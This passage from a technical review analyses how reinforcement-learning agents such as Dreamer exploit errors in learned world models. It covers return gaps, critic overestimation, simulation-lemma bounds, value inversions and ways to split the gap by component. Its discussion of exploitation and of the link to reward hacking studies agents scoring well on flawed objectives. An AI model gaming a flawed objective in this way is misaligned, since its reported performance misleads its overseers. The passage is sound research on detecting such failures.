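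The maze task suggests why. Only the Active agent reached the goal, while the offline agents, Passive and Tandem, wandered into areas where their world models had little data. Chen and colleagues divided the maze into cells and counted how often each cell on the agents' final routes appeared in the training data. The median count was 650 for the Active agent, 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent.

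The agents were also moving in the wrong direction just before they entered unfamiliar areas, while the world model's error was still low. Chen and colleagues conclude that training in imagination had already damaged the policy. The problem then grew in unfamiliar states, where bad predictions led to bad actions, which led to more unfamiliar states.

#### The critic's errors

Chen and colleagues compared the critic's values with real returns on 7 of the 31 tasks. The critics of both offline agents consistently gave high values to runs with low real returns, and their errors stayed well above the Active agent's throughout training. The paper plots these errors as curves and doesn't give averages, so the ranking of the agents is clearer than the exact size of the gap.

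The time limit probably does not explain this result. It creates a false gap that is larger for policies that earn more, and the Active agent usually earned more than the offline agents. The time limit should therefore have made the Active agent's error look larger, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite.

Overestimation is not perfectly correlated with poor performance. On a task in which a four-legged body runs using camera images, the Passive agent seemed less affected by its critic's errors. Even the Active agent's error exceeded the true value on some tasks, including one in which a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere. Fresh data therefore does not guarantee accurate values, and imagined rollouts can still drift towards familiar latent states with high predicted rewards.

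An earlier test on the same robot-arm task shows the risk of relying on one checkpoint. The Passive agent had a low score but also a low value error, which did not fit the general pattern. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds and tracked the error over time, the mismatch disappeared. They still doubt that value error is the best measure because of the bias from bootstrapping.

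#### Sharing one world model

The Tandem agent differs from the Active agent in both policy and world model. To separate the effects of these differences, Chen and colleagues ran a version in which the Tandem agent copied the Active agent's world model at every training step, so only the actor and critic were its own. In another version, the Passive agent trained inside the Active agent's finished world model throughout.

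When the two agents shared a world model, the Tandem agent did almost as well as the Active agent with a one-legged hopper, but still did much worse with a four-legged body. A world model that is good enough for one policy can therefore be inadequate for another. The return gap depends on both the policy and the model, so a small gap for the Active agent would not establish that its world model is safe for training other agents.

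The Tandem agent generally benefited from copying a model that the Active agent was still updating, but the Passive agent showed no such benefit from the finished model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Active agent's ongoing corrections can indirectly help a second policy, though they describe this as an idea for further experiments. These runs compare task scores and do not measure the critic's error, so they don't show how much of the return gap came from each part.

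#### How much fresh data is enough?

Chen and colleagues then let the Passive agent add some of its own experience. When 10% of the data came from its own policy, its score recovered to about the Active agent's level. Adding only 1% made training unstable on some tasks, and the agent sometimes did worse than with no new data. One possible reason is that performance improved after each small addition and then declined as the model overfitted to data that had stopped changing.

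An adaptive version restored performance to a similar level with less added data. Every 5,000 environment steps, it divided the world model's error on the agent's new runs by the model's error on data from the buffer. When the ratio exceeded 1.35, a sign that the policy was visiting unfamiliar states, the agent added 2,000 steps of its own experience. Across the 31 tasks, the added data averaged 5.67% of the original buffer, ranging from nothing on two tasks to 20.3% on a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target.

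The 5.67% figure counts only training data. Each check also required four real episodes, or 2,000 decisions in the control tasks, which is about as many as the agent adds when it fails the check. Total real interaction was therefore much higher. Chen and colleagues note that checking less often would reduce this extra interaction, and that a method with no real evaluation would be better.

The kind of data also mattered. Passive agents trained on the second half of the Active agent's buffer, which contains mostly successful behaviour, did worse than those trained on a mixture of both halves. A world model trained almost entirely on successful behaviour has less information about what happens when a policy makes a mistake. However, adding successful runs did not always help. In the maze, agents trained on the mixture did worse than those trained only on the first half, perhaps because the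 Active agent solved the maze so early that the second half was mostly repetition.

Data from an agent that explored for its own sake generally helped the offline agents, but on hard tasks much of it was irrelevant. On the four-legged running task, a reward that gave equal weight to exploration and the task produced better training data than the task reward alone.

In all these recovery experiments, Chen and colleagues report task scores and world model errors, but not whether the critic's values moved closer to the real returns. The results show that fresh data can repair performance, which is consistent with a smaller return gap but does not establish that the gap shrank.

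### Small gaps and changing signs

Not every agent has a large gap. *Dream-MPC* examines a planner that takes a few action sequences from the policy and adjusts each to increase its predicted return. The planner might exploit the model's errors because it optimizes directly against the model. The paper tests for this in a version built on the original Dreamer, without the uncertainty penalty that the full method uses.

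The paper compared predicted and actual returns at several points in training on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. It used three seeds, with ten episodes for each, and describes the differences as "quite small". It suggests this is because the planner looks only a short distance ahead and makes a new plan after every action, so it can correct some mistakes before they accumulate.

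This is limited evidence that such planners are safe from exploitation. The agent's final average was only 147 points, and the paper divides scores on this task by 1,000, so a gap that looks small on that scale could still be large compared with what the agent earned. The paper also finds that the learned model generally predicts rewards well, but acknowledges that models of other environments may be less accurate.

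The results were less reassuring on a harder task, controlling a running dog. As described above, TD-MPC2's critic overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them later. A related agent, BMPC, had smaller value errors. It trains its policy network to imitate its planner, which reduces the mismatch between the policy that the critic evaluates and the one that acts. BMPC also scored 678 on the task, compared with 358 for TD-MPC2.

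A version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner also had small value errors, but its policy performed poorly. When the researchers used its critic to evaluate BMPC's much better policy, the critic greatly underestimated the returns and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. It had apparently not been trained on the actions that lead to high returns. An agent can therefore have a small gap on its own policy but a large error on better policies, which may keep it from finding them.

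*Dream-MPC* also reports that episodes with low returns tend to have larger value errors. When BMPC's policy network acted alone, the rank correlation between return and error size was −0.74 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). It was −0.66 with BMPC's usual planner, which samples many action sequences, and −0.59 with the gradient-based planner. The paper suggests that replanning makes the agent less sensitive to the critic's mistakes.

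Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. Suppose a critic predicts 70 for every start and is right on average. An unlucky episode that earns 20 will have both a low return and an unavoidable error of 50. Averaging several runs from each start would help separate bad luck from overestimation.

### A claimed warning signal

Khassanov reports that DreamerV3 greatly overestimated rewards on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find a goal and rarely receives a reward. The comparison uses the average reward in the replay buffer, so it does not measure the return gap for the current policy. The reported 14-fold reduction from combining three remedies is a projection. The project's page labels it "model-predicted" and describes empirical validation as ongoing.

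The project also proposes an early warning signal, a fall in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and prior states during training. Khassanov reports that this fall came about 50,000 steps before the overestimation appeared. The correlation was −0.91. A reliable signal would be useful because an agent could monitor it without extra tests in the real environment.

The evidence for it is weak, however. The divergence falls steadily during training while the overestimation rises, and any two quantities with such trends will be strongly correlated. The six pairs of values on the project's page correlate at about −0.86 even with no delay. A falling divergence may also mean that the model is getting better at predicting the next state, which is what training is meant to achieve. A better test would check whether the signal also appears in runs without overestimation. Khassanov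 reports that a version of the maze with frequent rewards produced almost no mismatch, so that version would be a natural comparison.

The divergence also covers only one step, so it can miss errors that build up over a longer rollout, such as the fading information that Kwon and colleagues observed in their driving model.

One of the proposed remedies would strengthen the penalty on the divergence between the two states whenever the divergence falls below 0.5 nats. Standard DreamerV3 already switches off that penalty below 1 nat, so giving it more weight would have no effect unless that threshold were also lowered.

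## When does a gap show that the policy is exploiting the model?

A return gap points to exploitation when the world model's errors differ across policies and training has moved the policy towards those whose returns the model overestimates. A gap can also have simpler causes. The model's error may be similar for every policy, including those never trained in it, or the policy may have been chosen from several candidates because it had the highest imagined return.

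### Gaps from ordinary model error

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how large a gap a model of known accuracy can produce. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. In this section's notation, it reads:

$$|J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M})-J(\pi,\mathcal M)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

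Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the predicted reward, and δ is the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions over all states and actions. This distance is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. A reward error can recur at every step, so the formula multiplies $\varepsilon_R$ by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). A transition error can affect all later rewards, so the multiplier on δ grows with roughly the square of the effective horizon.

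The limit is often too loose to be useful. Suppose the reward predictions are perfect and δ is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the lemma allows a gap of 99 in a task where no return can exceed 100. With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, it allows a gap of 1,108, although no return can exceed 333.

Lobel and Parr trace the looseness to the proof, which lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step until the total exceeds 100%. They track the overlap between the real and imagined states instead. At least 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, which leads to a tighter bound:

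$$|J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M})-J(\pi,\mathcal M)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

This allows gaps of up to 49.7 and 256 in the two examples. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the bound, so no bound based on the same two error sizes can be smaller. In their real environment, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a small chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward. With a 1% chance and γ = 0.99, the gap is −49.7, and swapping the two environments makes it +49.7. The agent's actions have no effect in either environment, so the gap involves no exploitation.

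By the same reasoning, Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is optimal in the model falls short of the truly optimal one by at most twice the bound on the gap. The worst case occurs when the model underestimates the best policy's return and overestimates the chosen policy's return, both by the maximum amount. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives a similar limit for models that represent the world as a network of connected objects. When each step amplifies earlier errors faster than discounting shrinks them, this limit grows faster than linearly with the number of steps.

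Timor and colleagues separate the effects of reward and dynamics errors in a different way:

$$|J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M})-J(\pi,\mathcal M)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

The terms $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest one-step errors in the reward and in the position of the next state. The Lipschitz constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are the largest factors by which the dynamics, the reward and the policy, respectively, can magnify a difference between two inputs. If γ is 0.9, $L_r$ is 1, and $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are both 0.5, a reward error of 0.01 can add 0.10 to the gap, and a dynamics error of 0.01 can add 0.42.

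The bound applies only to deterministic dynamics, and only if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1. With DreamerV3's discount factor, meeting this condition requires that the policy and dynamics together barely magnify small differences between states. A walking robot close to falling over would probably break this condition.

Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 combinations of an environment, a policy and a deliberately perturbed model. The bound held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the gap. The factor was 29 for a standard family of control problems and 286 for synthetic environments. In the tightest case of each kind, the gap came within about 0.1% of the bound. A gap far below the bound is therefore normal and doesn't assure us that the policy isn't exploiting the model.

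A world model's training data can bias its predictions in one direction. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies and a world model together, describes world models as over-optimistic when successful demonstrations dominate their training data. Such a model can overestimate how well a clumsy policy performs, even if the policy has never trained in it. A model can also underestimate success. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares eight versions of a robot policy across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but strongly correlated with them.

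### The selection effect

Suppose ten policies each have a true return of 100, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The policy with the highest imagined return has an expected imagined return of about 115, because the highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, but its realized return is still 100. The expected imagined return would be about 108 with three policies and about 120 with thirty.

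Smith and Winkler (2006) named this bias the optimizer's curse. Running more imagined rollouts averages out the luck in individual rollouts, but it does not remove the bias, because the model's error about each policy stays the same.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for robots that train in several simulators with randomly chosen physical properties, such as mass and friction. Let $\hat J_n(\pi)$ be a policy's average return over n simulators. For any fixed policy, this is an unbiased estimate of the return over the full range of properties, but the maximum is biased upwards:

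$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] \ \ge\ \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_n(\pi)\big]$$

The truly best policy is always among the candidates, so the policy that scores highest on the sampled simulators does at least as well on them as the truly best policy. It scores higher whenever another policy happens to suit those simulators better. Muratore and colleagues call the difference simulation optimization bias and prove that the expected highest score never rises as the number of sampled simulators, n, increases.

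In the example of ten equal policies, selection creates a gap of 15 without any loss, because every candidate earns 100. Selection can lower the true return only when the policies' true returns differ. If one policy earns 100 and another earns 95, with the same errors as before, the model ranks the worse policy higher about 36% of the time. In those cases, chance error in the model leads to a worse choice. Exploitation therefore differs from harmless selection in that it lowers the true return, even though chance error can cause both.

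Errors that the policies share do not contribute to the selection effect. If the ten errors had a correlation of 0.75, selection would raise the winner's imagined return by about 7.7 instead of 15.4. An actor makes a large number of comparisons, but mostly between slight variations of one policy. The errors of those variations are probably correlated, which partly offsets the effect of making so many comparisons.

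In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) measured how much return is lost by picking the policy with the highest imagined return. For each of two simulated tasks, running and walking, they trained 45 policies with three standard algorithms, fitted a world model and froze it. They then made the selection from random pools of these policies. On the walking task, the normalized loss relative to the pool's best policy rose from 0.047 with pools of 8 to 0.083 with pools of 32. On the running task, the loss was already tiny and shrank with larger pools. The pools all came from the same 45 policies and one model per task, so the results do not establish how often a new training run would show either pattern.

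### Exploitation as a value inversion

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by the ranking of policies instead of the size of the gap. A model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J(\pi,\mathcal M) > J(\pi',\mathcal M) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi',\hat{\mathcal M}) > J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M})$$

This is a value inversion, like the one between the two maze routes. The definition keeps the reward function fixed and lets only the transitions differ. A model is exploitable if an inversion exists anywhere in the set, even if no actor finds it during training.

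By this definition, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The paper proves that an inversion exists whenever three conditions hold:

- The policy set contains an open subset, meaning some policy along with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities.
- Neither the model nor the real environment gives every policy the same return.
- The two do not rank all the policies identically.

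The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise its two returns. If some change raises the imagined return and lowers the realized one, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that form an inversion. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the two returns always increase together there. Each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so the agreement extends to the full set and the two rankings are identical.

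Restricting training to good policies does not avoid the problem. The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it does not directly cover a robot with continuous movements. It also gives no minimum size for the inversion, which could be too small to matter.

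The definition follows one Skalse and co-workers proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward function but poorly on the intended one. Their definition compares two reward functions in one environment, whereas this one compares two sets of transitions under one reward function. Any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. If π has the higher return in the real environment and π′ has the higher return in the model, we can define a new reward function that rewards the states and actions π′ visits more often than π in the real environment. π′ then has a higher return than π under the new reward function, without any error in the model.

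The reverse construction can fail. Suppose one reward function gives a reward for pressing a left button and another gives a reward for pressing a right button, regardless of the state. The two functions rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders, but changing the transitions cannot reverse either ranking because the rewards do not depend on the state.

The two problems also differ when the agent has only a short list of policies to choose from. Under mild conditions, there is always a proxy reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any strict preference, for example by treating two of them as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such general guarantee for transition models.

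### The safe horizon

Since some inversion almost always exists, a more useful question is how large it can be. The paper calls a model ε-exploitable if both sides of an inversion exceed ε. The real environment must favour one policy by more than ε, and the model must favour the other by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the tight simulation lemma rules this out whenever the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

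$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. This corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.909. A simpler but stricter rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives 10 steps.

The formula depends on the discount factor, not the length of an imagined rollout. DreamerV3's rollouts are short, but its discount factor gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. At that horizon, δ would have to be below about 0.000009 for the theorem to rule out inversions larger than 1. With δ = 0.01, the theorem rules out only inversions larger than 256.

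Since δ describes the worst single transition, one serious mistake can make the guarantee nearly useless. In the maze where the model treats a wall as open, the real and imagined dots end up in entirely different places, so δ is 1. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε, or 1.5 steps for inversions of 0.5, even if the model is perfect everywhere else.

Actual inversions can be much smaller than the theorem's limit. The paper gives two examples with three states and γ = 0.9, so no return can exceed 10. The largest inversions were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with limits of 8.79 and 8.52. The search covered only policies that choose the first action with the same probability in every state, so a wider set might contain larger inversions. The paper also constructs a pair of models that reaches the limit, so no formula based only on ε and δ can guarantee a longer safe horizon.

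### What an inversion implies about the two gaps

An inversion larger than ε requires the gaps of the two policies to differ by more than 2ε. Suppose π is the better policy in reality and π′ is the better one in the model:

$$J(\pi,\mathcal M)-J(\pi',\mathcal M)>\varepsilon, \qquad J(\pi',\hat{\mathcal M})-J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M})>\varepsilon$$

Adding these inequalities and grouping the terms by policy gives

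$$\underbrace{\big[J(\pi',\hat{\mathcal M})-J(\pi',\mathcal M)\big]}_{\Delta(\pi')}-\underbrace{\big[J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M})-J(\pi,\mathcal M)\big]}_{\Delta(\pi)}>2\varepsilon$$

Gaps of −5 and +5 have the same size but differ by 10, so their signs matter. Two examples show why the difference between gaps is more informative than their size.

| Case | Policy | Realized return | Imagined return | Return gap |
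|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | A | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Shared error | B | 90 | 140 | +50 |
| Unequal error | C | 100 | 99 | −1 |
| Unequal error | D | 97 | 102 | +5 |

The model overrates A and B by 50 each but still ranks them correctly. Its errors about C and D are much smaller, but it ranks them in the wrong order. C's real return is 3 higher than D's, while its imagined return is 3 lower, so their gaps differ by 6. A small average gap, like the one *Dream-MPC* reports for its planner, therefore cannot rule out a reversed ranking.

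A difference of more than 2ε is necessary for such an inversion but not sufficient. An inversion of any kind occurs exactly when the worse policy's gap exceeds the better policy's gap by more than the difference in their realized returns. In another three-state example, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* creates a second environment by mixing the original transition probabilities, weighted 70%, with a uniform distribution over the three states, weighted 30%. If the original is the real environment and the mixture is the model, always choosing the first action earns 5.70 in reality and 4.85 in the model. Always choosing the second earns 1.23 in reality and 1.86 in the model. The gaps are −0.85 and +0.63, so the model underestimates the better policy and overestimates the worse one. But the gaps differ by only 1.48, which is less than the real difference of 4.47, so the better policy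 still ranks higher in the model.

Ariq and Ahmad measured how much of the model's error cancels when comparing two trained policies. They divided the error in the difference between the policies' returns by the sum of the two absolute errors, so a ratio of 1 means no cancellation. For policies from the same training run, the ratio was 0.106 on the walking task and 0.674 on the running task. On the walking task, the model ranked 4.4% of pairs from the same run in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. On the running task, though, pairs from the same run had slightly less cancellation than other pairs, so related policies don't always share more error.

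### Comparing with a reference policy

An evaluator can separate shared error from policy-specific error by measuring the gap of a second policy in the same model:

$$\text{excess gap}=\Delta(\pi)-\Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A natural reference is the policy that collected the model's training data, because the model should be most accurate for that policy. If the trained policy has a gap of +50 and the reference has a gap of +48, the two policies share almost all of the error. If the reference gap is only +2, an excess of 48 remains to be explained.

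*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy for a ten-hero battle game that was trained on imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps. The world model was well calibrated on its own training data, but in games played by the trained policy it predicted 1.79 times the real number of tower falls. General optimism on all data therefore cannot explain the excess. This ratio covers only tower falls, so it doesn't measure the return gap.

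An excess gap can also arise without exploitation, because any policy that differs from the data-collecting one will visit less familiar states, where the model may be wrong even if training never rewarded its errors. A second reference policy helps to test this if it differs from the data-collecting policy about as much as the trained policy does but was not trained in this model. It could be trained in the real environment or in a separately fitted model. If its gap is just as large as the trained policy's, unfamiliar states are enough to explain the excess. If the trained policy's gap is larger, optimization against this model is the more likely cause.

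Testing both policies from the same start states may not make the comparison much more precise. Ariq and Ahmad found almost no correlation between the errors of two policies in matched 500-step runs (0.007 on the running task and 0.090 on the walking task). Matching the starts changed the standard deviation of the difference by less than 3%. They attribute this to the policies' trajectories diverging soon after the start. For long runs, an evaluator should therefore expect the uncertainty in the excess gap to be about as large as with separate starts:

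$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{excess}}\approx\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\pi}^2+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{ref}}^2}$$

If each gap has a standard error of 5, the excess has a standard error of about 7, so an apparent excess of 10 could easily be due to chance.

### Following the gap during optimization

Exploitation should increase as an actor keeps optimizing against the same model. To check this, an evaluator can save the actor at several points and run each version in both the real environment and one frozen copy of the world model. The model has to stay fixed because the gap depends on both the model and the policy.

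A growing gap has several possible meanings, depending on how the two returns move.

| Imagined return | Realized return | What the growing gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises less | The policy improves, but the model exaggerates the improvement |
| Rises | Falls | A value inversion between the earlier and later policies |
| Stays level | Falls | The model misses the damage |
| Falls | Falls further | The model ranks the two policies correctly but understates the damage |

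The second row shows the clearest sign of exploitation, because optimizing against the model raised the policy's imagined return and lowered its realized return. The evaluator still has to check that both changes are larger than their standard errors.

Ariq and Ahmad ran such a test on ten policies per task, giving each policy 500 further gradient steps against the frozen model. Realized returns fell by an average of 22.4 on the running task and 28.5 on the walking task. Imagined returns also fell, by 4.6 and 17.5, so the gap grew by about 18 and 11 without the expected rise in imagined return. The average result matches the last row of the table. Even so, the inversion rates were 30% on the running task and 20% on the walking task. Ariq and Ahmad conclude that the test shows consequential ranking errors but not systematic upward exploitation.

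One running policy had an especially large drop in realized return, from 328.8 to 150.0, while its imagined return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. The gap grew from 42.8 to 222.9. The ε-exploitable definition requires the differences in both imagined and realized return to exceed ε, so it counts this value inversion as no larger than the 1.3-point rise in imagined return, despite the loss of nearly 179 points in realized return. The definition measures how strongly the two rankings conflict, so an evaluator should report the loss of realized return separately.

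A small number of real episodes may fail to reveal even serious losses. Ariq and Ahmad also tested an auditing method that rejects a policy only when real results make it nearly certain that the policy is worse. With two or four audits, the method detected none of the failures caused by the extra training. With eight, it detected two-thirds of them on the running task and none on the walking task. Its confidence intervals are deliberately conservative, so a less strict method might detect more failures but also raise more false alarms.

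### Rank correlation across checkpoints

With many saved checkpoints, an evaluator can measure how well the model ranks them overall. *RACE* (2026), a paper on selecting robot policies, uses Spearman correlation, the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Ariq and Ahmad report Kendall correlations of 0.962 for running and 0.800 for walking. If there are no ties, the model ordered about 19 of the 990 policy pairs incorrectly for running and about 99 for walking.

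A high rank or linear correlation does not rule out a large gap, because adding 50 to every imagined return changes neither correlation. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a linear correlation of 0.99 between success rates in its learned robot simulator and in a conventional physics simulator. This supports using the learned simulator to compare policies, but does not by itself show that the learned simulator's success rates are accurate.

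A high correlation can also hide exploitation by the most important checkpoint. Suppose nine successive checkpoints have real success rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and the model ranks them correctly. A tenth checkpoint has learned to exploit the model, which ranks it first even though its real success rate is only 55%.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation, all ten checkpoints | 0.88 |
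| Spearman correlation, last five checkpoints | 0 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 11.5 percentage points |
| Normalized regret | 0.44 |

The overall correlation is high because the early checkpoints are easy to tell apart. Over the last five, where the choice is harder, the correlation is no longer reassuring. The Veo study uses the mean maximum rank violation, which takes each policy's worst ranking inversion, measured by the difference in real success, and averages these over the policies. *RACE* includes normalized regret, which is the real performance lost by choosing the checkpoint the model ranks first instead of the best one, divided by the range of real results. Here that is (90 − 55)/(90 − 10), or about 0.44. The model ranks the best checkpoint second, so testing its top two in the real environment would find it.

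A model that ranks existing policies well may still mislead an actor that trains against it. On the running task, Ariq and Ahmad's model had a Kendall correlation of 0.962 across the original 45 policies, but optimizing ten policies against it led to inversions. To detect exploitation, an evaluator therefore needs to include checkpoints from the optimization itself.

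## Which component causes the gap, and at which steps?

A Dreamer agent's return gap can come from its dynamics, its reward head or its critic. An evaluator can separate their contributions by starting with the full imagined return and replacing one component at a time with its real counterpart.

### Replacing one component at a time

From paired imagined and real rollouts, the evaluator computes four averages:

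1. $R_0$, the imagined return, applies the reward head and the critic to imagined states.
2. $R_1$ applies the same two networks to the posterior states of the real rollouts.
3. $R_2$ uses the real rewards but keeps the critic's value for the last posterior state.
4. $R_3$ also replaces the critic's value with the real return after that state, which makes it the realized return.

The gap is then the sum of three differences, because the middle terms cancel:

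$$R_0-R_3=\underbrace{(R_0-R_1)}_{\text{dynamics}}+\underbrace{(R_1-R_2)}_{\text{reward head}}+\underbrace{(R_2-R_3)}_{\text{critic}}$$

In this example, the model overestimates the return by 50:

| States | Rewards | Value after the rollout | Total | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | Predicted: 30 | Critic: 60 | 90 | |
| Posterior | Predicted: 20 | Critic: 40 | 60 | 30 (dynamics) |
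| Posterior | Real: 15 | Critic: 40 | 55 | 5 (reward head) |
| Posterior | Real: 15 | Real: 25 | 40 | 15 (critic) |

The last replacement requires real runs that continue well past the end of the imagined rollout, because stopping them at a time limit would add a false gap to the critic's term.

Dreamer's λ-return is a weighted average of the returns of rollouts of every length up to the horizon, with the critic estimating the return beyond the end of each rollout. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the same split holds at each length, so an evaluator can compute the split for every length and average the results with the λ-return's weights. With λ = 0.95 and 15 predicted steps, the full-length rollout gets 49% of the weight.

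### Why the order matters

The split depends on the order of the replacements. Suppose the evaluator inserts the real rewards first, then the real remaining return, then the posterior states. The total falls from 90 to 75 after the first replacement and to 40 after the second. The total no longer depends on the states at that point, so replacing them changes nothing and the dynamics term is zero.

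| Order of replacement | Dynamics | Reward head | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, rewards, final value | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Rewards, final value, states | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| Average over all six orders | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The average over all orders is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It removes the arbitrary choice of order, but it is not clearly better here, because some orders combine real rewards with the critic's value for an imagined state that the real run never reached. Replacing the states first is easier to interpret, because it tests the reward head and the critic on real experience. The dynamics term then contains all of the gap caused by giving those networks the wrong states.

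### Wrong continuation predictions

$R_0$ and $R_1$ use the continuation head's predictions to weight later rewards, while $R_2$ uses the real endings, so the continuation head's errors would be counted in the reward head's term. To separate the two heads' errors, the evaluator can add a step after substituting the posterior states, replacing the predicted continuation probabilities with the recorded endings before inserting the real rewards.

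Suppose the head predicts a 98% chance of continuing at every step of an episode that does not end. After 15 steps, a critic value of 40 points counts as only about 30. A critic trained on these reduced returns also learns values that are too low, and this part of the error appears in the critic's term.

A missed ending is harder to attribute to the right component. If a real walker falls at step 10 and the episode ends, there are no posterior states after that step. Replacing the imagined states with posterior ones therefore removes all the later imagined rewards, and that part of the gap is attributed to the dynamics. This happens even if the model predicted the fall perfectly and only the continuation head failed to classify it as an ending. Running the head on the last posterior state of each finished episode can reveal the head's error.

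### Hallucinated reward error

A reward head can be right on every real state but wrong on the states the model produces. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for a hit, or 20 if the hit is in the centre of a target.

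The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. When a bullet is just below a target, the patches for some of the target's pixels do not include the bullet, so the predicted explosion is garbled. A reward function that follows the rules of the game gives 0 points because the predicted image contains no proper explosion. An agent that plans with these predictions therefore scores such shots as losing a point and earning nothing.

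This reward function makes no errors on real images, so its term in the split is zero. For a shot that hits the centre, the missing 20 points appear as −20 in the dynamics term. The error can also be positive if a reward head assigns reward to a visual glitch. Song and Cai similarly separate a reward model's own error from the error from applying it to imagined states.

Talvitie measures the problem by running the model and the environment in parallel with the same actions. If $s_t$ is the real state at step t, $z_t$ the model's state and $a_t$ the action, the hallucinated reward error is

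$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)|\,\big]$$

In a deterministic environment, this quantity is an upper bound on the error in the model's value for any policy whose actions don't depend on the state, such as a random one. It is never larger than the usual bound, which adds the reward error on real states to a penalty for every wrong imagined state. It can be much smaller, because a wrong state adds nothing to it if the state receives the right reward. The bound doesn't cover an actor that reacts to the state.

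In the version of Shooter with the small patches, planning failed even with the perfect reward function. Talvitie then trained a reward model on the flawed states that the dynamics model generated, labelling each with the reward the environment gave at the same step. Planning with this reward model and a dynamics model trained to keep its rollouts stable performed about as well as planning with a perfect model, although the dynamics model still could not predict the explosion correctly.

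A large dynamics term therefore does not prove that the dynamics need repair. To check whether they do, an evaluator can train a copy of the reward head on some of the imagined states, labelled the same way, and measure how much the dynamics term shrinks on the rest.

The critic has the same weakness. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020) points out that a model can produce states the agent cannot reach or has rarely visited. The critic's values for these states are essentially arbitrary, since they depend on how the network was initialized and how it generalizes. If an imagined rollout ends in such a state, the arbitrary value also enters the dynamics term.

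### Splitting the dynamics term by step

The dynamics term can be divided further to show how much each real step contributes. At step t, the evaluator takes the posterior state and lets the model predict the next state, $\hat s_{t+1}$. The encoder produces the posterior state $s_{t+1}$ for the same moment. The evaluator then imagines the rest of the rollout from each of these two states and compares the returns:

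$$R_0-R_1=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{H-t-1}(\hat s_{t+1})-\hat V_{H-t-1}(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Here H is the rollout length, and $\hat V_k$ is the average imagined return over k further steps, including the critic's value at the end. The calculation needs many imagined rollouts but no additional real data. Shmueli and Shperberg prove this identity for costs. Ariq and Ahmad give a version for endless tasks, and *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one for tasks of fixed length.

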